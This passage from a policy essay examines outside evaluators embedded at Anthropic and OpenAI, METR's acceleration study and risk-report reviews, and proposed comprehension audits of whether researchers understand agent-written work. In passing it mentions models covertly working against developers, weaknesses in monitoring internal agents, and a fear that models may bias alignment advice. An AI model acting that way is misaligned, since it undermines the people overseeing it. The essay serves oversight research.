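| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports. OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. |
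| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second test of its monitoring agreed in outline | A first phase limited to that one run | METR publishes. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internals of models during training | A first phase | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish some of them. |
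| OpenAI and Transluce | An agreed part of the same programme on alignment and safeguards | A first phase | The same general terms as for METR |

METR's broad access at Anthropic has an advantage that is hard to see in the table. If METR notices something odd, it can change what it is investigating. At OpenAI, METR has access to a single training run. It can set its own priorities and revise its searches within that run, but it would have to negotiate for more access to examine another team's work.

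Both companies control whether the outside assessors keep their access. OpenAI's assessors have a set task or period and need OpenAI's agreement to do further work. Anthropic has announced no end date for the access it gives, but that access depends on the company's own commitment, not a regulator's order.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, which tests biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. The company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, and it would be unfortunate if only one small team ever came close to that.

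### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of research acceleration is the closest anyone has come to an outside test of a lab's claims about its own automation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They did about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, headcount and the use of AI. They took no payment, but they used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

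The assessors worked from scores, internal training metrics and conversations with people who could explain them. They did not try the unreleased models themselves or ask to. Brinsa singles out the dates when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. These dates let METR put models that the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

The doubling METR estimated is relative to Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and applies only to well-specified tasks. Most but not all of the team held this view, and a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out the qualification about tasks and said that the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

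The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this ratio, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of which models to include and how to treat task difficulty widens the range further.

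| Estimate of the speed-up | Value |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times |
| Confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The lowest row does not fit the headline claim well. METR offered two explanations: the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturated. The best models already get most of the questions right, so the benchmarks are less useful for measuring further gains.

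Inside access made a difference to this part of the work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that hard to argue. Including them also raised the estimate to about 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier with one of its smaller models.

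METR was less sure about the cause of the speed-up. It estimated AI's share at 80 percent. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, AI added 0.8 times the old pace, and without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. With the same share, AI would have added only 0.24 times the old pace if the true speed-up were 1.3 times, and 1.6 times the old pace if it were 3 times. A company at the low end would be very different from one at the high end. Tadepalli also objects that the 80 percent share is too high.

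The staff could not settle the question either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on Slack, the average respondent felt about twelve times faster at their own work with the best internal model. METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up still has to wait for its training run.

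Two of these findings matter more than the doubling for judging whether humans direct the research. The first is METR's report that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life". This is the best outside evidence that people at Anthropic were still doing essential work in the autumn of 2026, but people can do essential work without controlling where the research goes. The second is the remark from the researcher who now tries far more ideas, and so has far more results to judge. An assessor asked about human direction would have followed up that remark by finding out how closely anyone examined the extra results.

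Lorica notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. If that is right, METR's account of who does the essential work could soon be out of date.

### What the public could not see

For the acceleration study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one in the October terms. Its redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

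Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged in a post quoted by Brinsa that the redactions made the work harder to check. McCandlish defended them with the company's argument that the details could help other labs. That argument is reasonable for training methods but much weaker for evidence about whether humans direct the research. For example, knowing that reviewers spend eleven minutes on a typical change would do little to help a rival train a model.

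Even with the narrower redaction categories, a second acceleration study might have some of the same pages redacted. The October terms still protect model architectures, and Anthropic's announcement gives computing and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive.

I worry more about one recorded instance of the company controlling the scope of the evaluators' work than about that control in theory. That instance deserves more attention than the redactions have received.

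Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion about this, and METR disclosed the change, so the public knows the question went unanswered. A lab with an embarrassing review process would gain more by refusing such a question early than by redacting the answer.

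### Reviews of the risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are shorter and cheaper than the acceleration study, and several are sharply critical. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly based on a survey of how its staff used them. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and a framing that could sway the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative.

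The larger fault was in the argument, where Anthropic concentrated on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before then. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Readers who checked only whether METR agreed would have missed that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

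In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and reached a similarly split verdict. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

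That review had the least favourable terms of the autumn. Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything, and the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Yet Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The acceleration study had far deeper access but lost most of its best evidence to redaction. One likely reason is that reviewers who see fewer secrets include fewer that the company would want to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor guide to how open a company has been.

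Companies also set the thresholds that evaluators test them against. Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for automated research among its changes from the previous report. METR's finding that the models had plausibly crossed an early warning line depends on where the company set it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a post quoted by Mowshowitz, interpreting the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

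METR's work also covers people's ability to stop AI agents. During 2026 it reported previously unknown weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents.

### How much assurance is that?

An "audit" can mean a week of testing or years of continuous inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, an auditor examines a system for a limited time and with limited access, much as outside testers have done for the labs in recent years. Level 4 requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor, and that governments could rely on in a treaty. Access and resistance to deception increase from level 1 to level 4.

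METR's eleven weeks went well beyond ordinary product testing, but the assessors still depended on records that Anthropic supplied and on staff who chose to be candid. That access is enough to detect approval becoming a formality, because a lab that hasn't noticed the change has no reason to falsify its logs. It would also reveal much selective reporting, as it did when METR compared the private and public wording of the August report. But to rule out a concealed automated project, an evaluator would need to establish that the lab had shown it every system, which fifteen interviews cannot do.

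Level 4 would be expensive and does not yet exist, so it is a poor standard for judging current work. A regulator asking about honest drift could accept a low level of assurance this year, but a rival government deciding whether to halt its own research would need a higher one.

### Are evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work is similar in that both kinds of inspector sit near the staff, see records the public cannot, and can notice a problem before it appears in a quarterly filing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He also asked for them to check safety practices and report incidents, which is close to an examiner's job.

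Their powers are quite different.

| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A government regulator | An independent nonprofit |
| Basis of access | Law | The company's consent |
| If the institution withholds a record | The regulator can compel it | METR can say publicly that it did not get it |
| If the finding is bad | The regulator can order changes or impose penalties | METR can publish the finding |
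| What the public learns | Usually little about individual examinations | A report with redactions |

METR does better on the last row, because anyone can read its opinion of Anthropic, while bank supervision is largely confidential and depositors have to trust the regulator. On the other rows, METR's arrangement falls short of bank supervision. The audits that Illinois will require by law from 2028, or government staff inside the labs as IFP has proposed, would be closer to it.

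### Friends, funders and free tokens

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. Gyges wrote in September, after Amodei's proposal but before Anthropic published its terms, and made four main complaints.

METR's staff are too close to the people they assess. METR has acknowledged that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. One member of the acceleration study's team had also discussed a role at Anthropic and received an offer. The member declined the offer, METR disclosed it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

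In METR's defence, it has criticised Anthropic repeatedly and in detail. It even pointed out a miscounted survey answer, which reviewers trying to please their friends would be unlikely to do. Expertise is also scarce, and most people who can interpret a training log have worked with, or near, people at the labs. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would help because a team with no friends at the company could rerun them. But we can't tell from METR's record what reviewers without ties to Anthropic would have written, and disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it.

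Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR refuses cash from labs but accepts tokens, which have a market price. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, helped fund the organisation METR grew out of, and Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges says METR has mostly cut its ties to Coefficient, but it received ten million dollars from a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR all along but admits to having no proof.

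The tokens seem the easier problem to fix, since a public fund could buy them at list price. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should make it less dependent on any one supporter. A larger budget does not solve the wider problem that much of the money for AI safety comes from people who grew rich from AI.

Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. If Anthropic had 3,000, fifteen interviews would reach one in 200 of them. Auditors routinely rely on samples, so a small sample doesn't rule out a sound audit, provided that the auditor draws it. Six people could examine a few hundred approvals chosen at random from the whole company, but they could not monitor every team, and nobody should describe their presence as if they did.

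The hardest complaint to answer is that the arrangement depends on Anthropic's consent, which Anthropic can withdraw. METR noted in the acceleration study that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A public expulsion would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but a company can also decline occasional requests or drop particular topics. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason not to object, even without friends at the company.

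Gyges goes too far in concluding from all this that METR cannot be a meaningful check, if a check means a source of information the company does not write itself. METR has told the public things about Anthropic's evidence that Anthropic had not. The argument is much stronger against treating METR as a substitute for a regulator. Labs also have some legitimate reasons for caution. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a lab about to hand over training data would want to know about such incidents.

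### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz thinks the November agreements fall well short of that pledge. Assessors under these agreements get selected resources for selected questions. OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord but didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

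Goodfire's role is particularly hard to describe as independent assessment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, which counts in favour of its independence. The work could be valuable for safety without the public learning much from it.

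OpenAI has a fair defense, part of which Mowshowitz gives. It acted voluntarily, chose credible partners and good questions, and called the agreements a first phase. Apollo's two promised reports may also be more useful than a broad assignment that six people could never complete. If OpenAI widens the access when the pilots end, the current shortfall will look like caution, but if it merely renews them, it will have failed to meet Altman's pledge.

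### Asking about human direction

An embedded team could directly test a lab's claim that humans direct its research, if the lab agreed. Following Apollo's method, the lab would first break the claim into parts that evidence could contradict.

| The lab's claim | What the evaluators would examine | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People choose the research goals | Agents' original lists of ideas, planning documents and the reasons staff gave at the time | Managers nearly always adopt the agents' ranking and record no reason of their own |
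| People understand what they approve | A random sample of approvals, the time each took, and conversations with the approvers | Approvers cannot explain why a comparison was fair |
| People can stop the work | Records of past halts and an unannounced drill on a small training run | Agents keep working, or nobody knows who may give the order |

Anthropic's October terms appear broad enough for all of this. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI would cause a problem in the middle row, because Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule matters little for a question about server logs, which exist whatever anyone says about them. But evaluators learn whether a reviewer understood an experiment largely by talking to the reviewer. Before Apollo could publish a finding that OpenAI's staff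 did not understand work they had approved, OpenAI would have to attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. A lab and its evaluators could avoid this problem by agreeing beforehand to treat certain conversations as examinations, with a fixed method and results that the evaluators may publish without naming anyone.

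## Testing whether researchers understand the work they approve

Testing lab staff on their own research is worthwhile only if they might fail, and statements from people at OpenAI give some reason to think they might. On September 14, 2026, Daniel Selsam, a researcher there, published *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* (Wright, 2026) concentrated on its warning about the end of humanity. In a later passage, Selsam wrote that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to make research driven by models truly their own, and he admitted to barely looking at raw code any more, a line that Bodkin and colleagues quote. They also quote an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon, who said that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the Astra model to read what the first one produced, although people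 were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

Anthropic seems to be heading the same way. Boris Cherny, who created its coding agent Claude Code, published a ladder of AI adoption in July and put the company on step 3, "pushing toward 4". As Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, people at step 3 manage by exception, and at step 4 Claude starts most of the agents itself. Neither step includes a check on whether anyone understands the result.

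People can stop reading code and still understand their research. Programmers stopped reading the machine code that compilers produce decades ago and are still considered in control of their software. But a compiler translates decisions the programmer has already made, while an agent makes many of the decisions itself. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, claimed in the headline of an article on Pachocki that nobody really edits code any more. According to The Decoder, though, Pachocki said he would not let AI "take the reins and design the whole thing". Selsam lists designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments among the things that still hold research back. By these accounts, OpenAI's staff had handed the coding over to AI but still did at least part of the design.

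Every, a technology publication, describes an OpenAI agent that ran into an infrastructure fault at night, while its researcher and the on-call engineer were asleep. The agent diagnosed the fault and worked around it, writing down its reasoning as it went, and delivered the data by morning. The researcher could have read those notes to make sure the workaround hadn't affected the data, or could have used the data without checking.

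An agent can also work for a long time without teaching its user anything. In *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher (2026) describes letting GPT-6 Astra organise its own work on a new variant of the Python programming language. After 35 hours and about four billion tokens, it had produced a lot of code but nothing of value, and Ronacher had no better idea of how to run such a project. This was one programmer's weekend experiment, and a lab would presumably stop a failing project sooner.

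### An experiment with 52 programmers

Remarks like these are candid, but they come from a few people who chose to speak. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two Trio tasks and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, based on the older model GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

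The group with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.) The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which matters because much of reviewing agents' work is finding out why code is wrong. The median participant in the group without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the group with it, and Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing those errors.

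Scores depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Twelve participants relied on it to write or repair their code, and their groups averaged between 24 and 39 percent. Another twelve asked it about concepts or had it explain the code it wrote, and their groups averaged 65 percent or more. Two of these twelve participants had the assistant write all their code and then questioned it until they understood what it had written. For most of the session they looked just like the people who delegated and learned little, so a log of who wrote the code would not have distinguished them.

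But the participants chose their own way of working, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The groups were also tiny, the tasks took less than an hour, and paid volunteers had no particular reason to remember Trio. Lab researchers start with far more expertise. Shen and Tamkin didn't test agents, but they plausibly expect them to do more damage than a chat assistant because agents require even less of the user.

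Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 participants in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while people who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, assistance harmed later unaided work, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. People seem to lose understanding when they hand over the work, but not necessarily when they use AI to learn about it. A regulator therefore can't infer from a team's heavy use of agents that its members no longer understand their research, so someone has to ask them.

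### How a comprehension audit works

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent experts. If they can't, the lab pauses whatever depends on that research.

The auditors must first learn the lab's systems well enough to question specialists, so they need the embedded access that some evaluators now have. They then follow the lab's plans, code and experiments to find contributions to examine. A contribution is work that someone is accountable for and that changes the lab's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset or a finished experiment. It may include hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed them and accepted the results answers for all of it. In the duplicate-code example, the contribution would be the filter and the conclusion that it helps.

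The auditors prepare without notifying the team. They read the design documents, code, results and decision records, looking for signs that somebody understood the work when they approved it. They cannot fail a team at this stage, only in the meeting. They may decide that a meeting is unnecessary and write a short report explaining why, but they must hold the meeting if they picked the contribution at random.

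The team learns only then that it has been chosen. It decides who attends, though the auditors can call in others who played a material part. The meeting follows soon enough that nobody has time to learn the system from scratch. If the team misses the deadline, the lab must treat the contribution as having failed until the meeting takes place.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. Contributors can use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but they can't use AI to analyse it or compose answers. They must say when an answer draws on something they learned after the work was finished. Different people can answer different questions, as long as someone can address each important aspect of the work.

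How well researchers need to understand the work varies, because nobody can fully explain how a large model behaves. The questions in the table are examples based on the duplicate-code filter.

| Required understanding | What it covers | A question about the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Design, how the software behaves, and the process that led to it | What does the filter do with two files that differ only in their comments? |
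| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results | How large was the improvement, and on which tests did it disappear? |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour | Why does the model learn more from varied code? ("Nobody knows" is an acceptable answer.) |

A fictional case in the proposal, drafted by Claude and edited by the human authors, shows why the auditors need follow-up questions. A team has built a system that runs many training trials and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. Agents wrote about 70 percent of the code, people reviewed every change, and the automatic tests all pass. The team's leader explains the design fluently. Then an auditor asks what happens to a trial that stops early, and the leader answers that the system leaves it out of the ranking. The code actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the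 completed trials, so an unfinished model could rank first. Nobody in the room knows whether this has ever happened, and the auditors fail the team.

In a second fictional case, an engineer gets a strange benchmark result, reruns the test, reports the second score and can't justify discarding the first. The team passes because the engineer knows what happened and the audit does not grade scientific judgement. This rule is sensible, because otherwise every disputed experiment could become a failed audit. But understanding is hard to separate from judgement. Someone who cannot explain why a comparison was fair lacks part of what it takes to direct research, and a lenient auditor could excuse many gaps in understanding as errors of judgement.

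The auditors can give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing a lesser gap, or a failure. After a failure, the lab must pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the auditors have checked that the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that the team can't use the appeal to gain time to study. An oversight retrospective, by comparison, counts defects already in the work and has no power to stop anything.

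Other industries already examine people in this way. American nuclear regulators, for example, test reactor operators before licensing them. But those operators run machines whose physics is well understood, and AI researchers don't have that advantage.

### How many audits are enough?

No team of auditors could question every researcher about everything, so the method relies on sampling. Suppose that a share *p* of a lab's contributions would fail an audit. One contribution picked at random passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the results are independent, *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one failure is whatever remains:

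detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a quarter of the contributions would fail, 17 audits are enough for 99 percent confidence of catching one:

1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 0.992

Sixteen audits fall just short. If only 5 percent would fail, the same confidence takes 90 audits:

1 − 0.95^90 ≈ 0.990

| Share that would fail | Audits for 90% detection | Audits for 99% detection | Chance that 17 audits find a failure |
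|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 | 99% |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 83% |
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 58% |

Bodkin and colleagues suggest that 17 audits a quarter would be a modest number. That many would reliably expose a lab where researchers no longer understand much of the work they approve, but could easily miss the problem in its early stages. Even if a lab passed all 17, the result would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with about 16 percent of its work failing.

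The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but in a real lab they would probably cluster. A team with too many agents and too few people is likely to misunderstand most of its projects, while another team understands nearly all of its own. In an extreme case, a quarter of teams would fail every audit and the rest would pass every audit. If the 17 audits then covered only four teams, they would amount to four independent tests, and the chance of finding a failure would drop from 99 percent to about 68 percent. Auditors can limit this problem by spreading the sample across teams.

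The formula also assumes that auditors select contributions at random. It no longer applies if managers can steer auditors towards their best-run projects. Auditors may also have good reason to start with certain teams, such as those whose output has tripled while their review comments have dwindled. That should find failures faster, but the failure rate among suspicious projects can't be used to estimate the rate across the lab. Under the proposal, auditors would therefore select some contributions at random and report those results separately.

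The formula also holds only if auditors recognise every failure they meet. If confident answers led them to miss half of the failures, a true failure rate of 25 percent would look like 12.5 percent, and they would need 35 audits instead of 17 to have a 99 percent chance of detecting at least one failure.

### Fewer comments on longer changes

When failures are rare, auditors need good clues about where to look, and falling review activity may be one. In the open-source study by Bodkin and colleagues, people reviewed ordinary code changes about as often in June 2026 as in early 2024, but wrote less than half as many comments per thousand lines.

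Part of that fall comes from changes getting larger. The study's monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to about 600. Comments per change fell much less, by about 24 percent, from roughly 1.45 to 1.10. If the extra lines are mostly machine-generated files, which the study counts, reviewers may be nearly as careful as before. If they contain new logic, each comment now has to cover much more code.

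The study also followed 42 "fleet" accounts, each of which had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' accepted changes in early 2024, but only a fifth by June 2026. Among projects active throughout, the reviewed share in June 2026 was still 44 percent, so much of the apparent drop came from a changing mix of projects. The study also cannot cleanly compare work done with and without AI. It found traces of AI in about 17 percent of the latest changes, but many tools leave no trace, so the "ordinary" changes must include plenty of AI-written code.

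All of this is weak evidence about frontier labs. Open-source contributors often know each other only through written comments, while colleagues at a lab can settle questions in person. Lab staff may also be more expert than the average open-source reviewer, but they have many more agents to keep up with, so their understanding could be better or worse than the study suggests. The reviewers in the study also weren't asked to explain any change they had approved.

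### Cramming, capture and blame

Researchers can prepare for an oral examination by studying work they didn't understand when they approved it. Short notice makes this harder, and auditors can compare the answers with records from the time of the decision. They should be suspicious if a team explains a system fluently but left no notes on it. Researchers could also cheat by using AI during the meeting. In the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though they were paid a flat fee and had little to gain. About 25 percent still did in a second pilot with sterner warnings. The cheating stopped only after Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and recorded participants' screens. Auditors should therefore hold these meetings in person.

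The proposal would forbid labs to punish anyone for a poor result, in order to remove the motive for cheating. Researchers will still have some motive, because a failed audit can halt a release that hundreds of their colleagues have been working towards. Cramming for an audit makes the lab's statistics less reliable, but it does less harm to safety, because somebody ends up understanding the system. The prospect of an audit may also make researchers check work more closely. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

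Auditors may grade too leniently because they fear losing a client. There are few frontier labs, so an auditing firm that loses one loses a large part of its market, and a grade for understanding is easier to inflate than a count of three-minute reviews. The proposal would have the law require the audits, let someone other than the lab choose the auditors, rotate them, and have the review board watch for drifting standards. Recordings of the meetings would help most, because a second team could grade the same answers without knowing the first result. Until a law requires these measures, the auditors will depend on the lab's goodwill, as METR does at Anthropic.

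The audit could also turn engineers into scapegoats. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could not control. A reviewer with 200 changes to approve each week would fit that description. The proposal makes responsibility for understanding collective and requires a senior executive to put things right after a failure. This is a good answer provided that the remedy can include fewer agents or more reviewers. If executives can just tell the same five people to understand ten times as much, the audit will make their overload worse.

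### Cost, delay and hidden projects

The audits themselves would require little labor by the standards of a frontier lab. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would occupy two auditors full-time for three months, or about 1,000 hours. Four lab staff would attend each ninety-minute meeting, for a total of 132 hours, and lab staff would spend perhaps 150 hours in all, not counting the time needed to set up access and train the auditors. Detecting a 5 percent failure rate would take 90 audits. At two audits a week, one pair of auditors would need most of a year, so a lab that wanted the result within a quarter would need about four pairs.

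Delay would be a far greater burden. A lab that pauses a release while its competitors carry on could lose customers and its lead, so it will be tempted to soften the grades or define "dependent release" narrowly. If the only person who understands an important system leaves, the proposal gives the remaining team about two months to relearn it before they must stop building on it. Researchers at frontier labs change jobs often, so this rule alone might cause more pauses than the agents do. It would also give labs a reason to write better documentation.

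Comprehension audits offer little protection against a concealed automated project, because auditors can question people only about work the auditors know exists. Bodkin and colleagues reply that frontier research needs so much computing power that a lab's own governance would notice the project. That argument holds for a rogue team's project, but not for one that the lab's leaders have approved, because they control the governance. An outsider would need separate evidence of how the lab uses its chips.

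### Could AI do the reviewing instead?

The most consequential objection is that human understanding may no longer be worth insisting on. Labs now produce too many changes for people to read every line, but agents can read a whole change in seconds. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* gives the example of chess engines, whose best moves are often too advanced for anyone to understand fully. People trust the engines anyway because they are unquestionably better at chess. If AI reviewers come to catch more errors than human reviewers, requiring people to follow every argument might slow research without making it safer.

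Chess engines earned that trust by winning games, and anyone can see who won. Some results in AI research are similarly easy to check, such as whether a program runs faster. But it may take years to learn whether a research direction was wise or a safety test measured the right thing. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an August 2026 study from AI as Normal Technology, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models may do better, but in this case the human experts applied a standard that the agents had not met on their own.

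AI reviewers may also share the faults of the AI they review. Asking a second Astra to read the first one's code, as roon describes, will catch slips, but the two copies are likely to have the same blind spots. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, Selsam fears, without offering direct evidence, that models may already be close to systematically biasing their advice about alignment. If this is even partly right, AI review would be least reliable on research meant to make AI safe.

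Some researchers accept the risk. Bodkin and colleagues point to a published agenda for automating AI research without human inspection, and to a startup called Recursive that embraces self-improving AI and relies on automated review. Both acknowledge that safety is still unsolved. The proposal would keep requiring humans until someone makes a strong case that a lab can safely do without them, which rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to drop the requirement.

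A lab should also not be able to use the quality of its AI reviewers as evidence to a regulator that people are in charge of its research. If those reviewers caught every serious flaw, the research might be perfectly safe, but a lab whose staff could not explain it would still be wrong to say that people directed it. The lab could instead argue openly that human direction is no longer necessary, and outsiders could judge that argument on its merits.

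AI can still help people understand the work. The programmers who questioned the assistant about its code did well on the quiz, and a lab could encourage the same habit by having agents explain their experiments and researchers challenge the explanations. The audit would then test, in a conversation without AI, whether the researchers had retained that understanding.

### A method without a trial

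No frontier lab is known to have piloted comprehension audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted embedded evaluators, but neither has publicly committed to having them test what staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues call the lack of practical experience a meaningful limitation and describe their grading rules as immature. Their proposed pilot would have no power to halt anything. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately, and the pilot would count as successful on consistency of grading if they agreed on at least 90 percent of the grades.

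Agreement between the auditors would show that they apply the rules in the same way, but both could still be wrong. According to the proposal, if the pilot found hardly any gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the examination was too easy. The lab could help settle this by sending in a few decoys, capable researchers who had played no part in a contribution and had only a day to study it, without telling the auditors which teams were genuine. If the decoys passed as often as the real contributors, the audit would be measuring general expertise and quick preparation, and a lab could pass it even if nobody there had understood the work when they approved it.

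## Whistleblowers and protected reporting

Careful and careless approvals can look the same on file, but researchers who approve an agent's work know whether they read it, and colleagues who sit near them may know too. Any of these researchers could tell an outsider without having to take a test.

Objections often leave little trace in a lab's records. A planning document might record that a team decided to scale up a filter for duplicate code, but not that an engineer thought the comparison behind the decision was unfair and a manager asked the engineer to drop the point. If a project were concealed, an inspector would not know to ask for its records. Someone who had worked on it, or had noticed colleagues missing from their usual teams, might be the first to tell an outsider that it existed.

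Nominal approval, in which reviewers approve work without reading it, is awkward to report, even though many people may witness it. Each reviewer sees mostly one queue of changes, and nobody has ordered anything improper. A reviewer who complains also admits to having taken part.

### Where a report can stop

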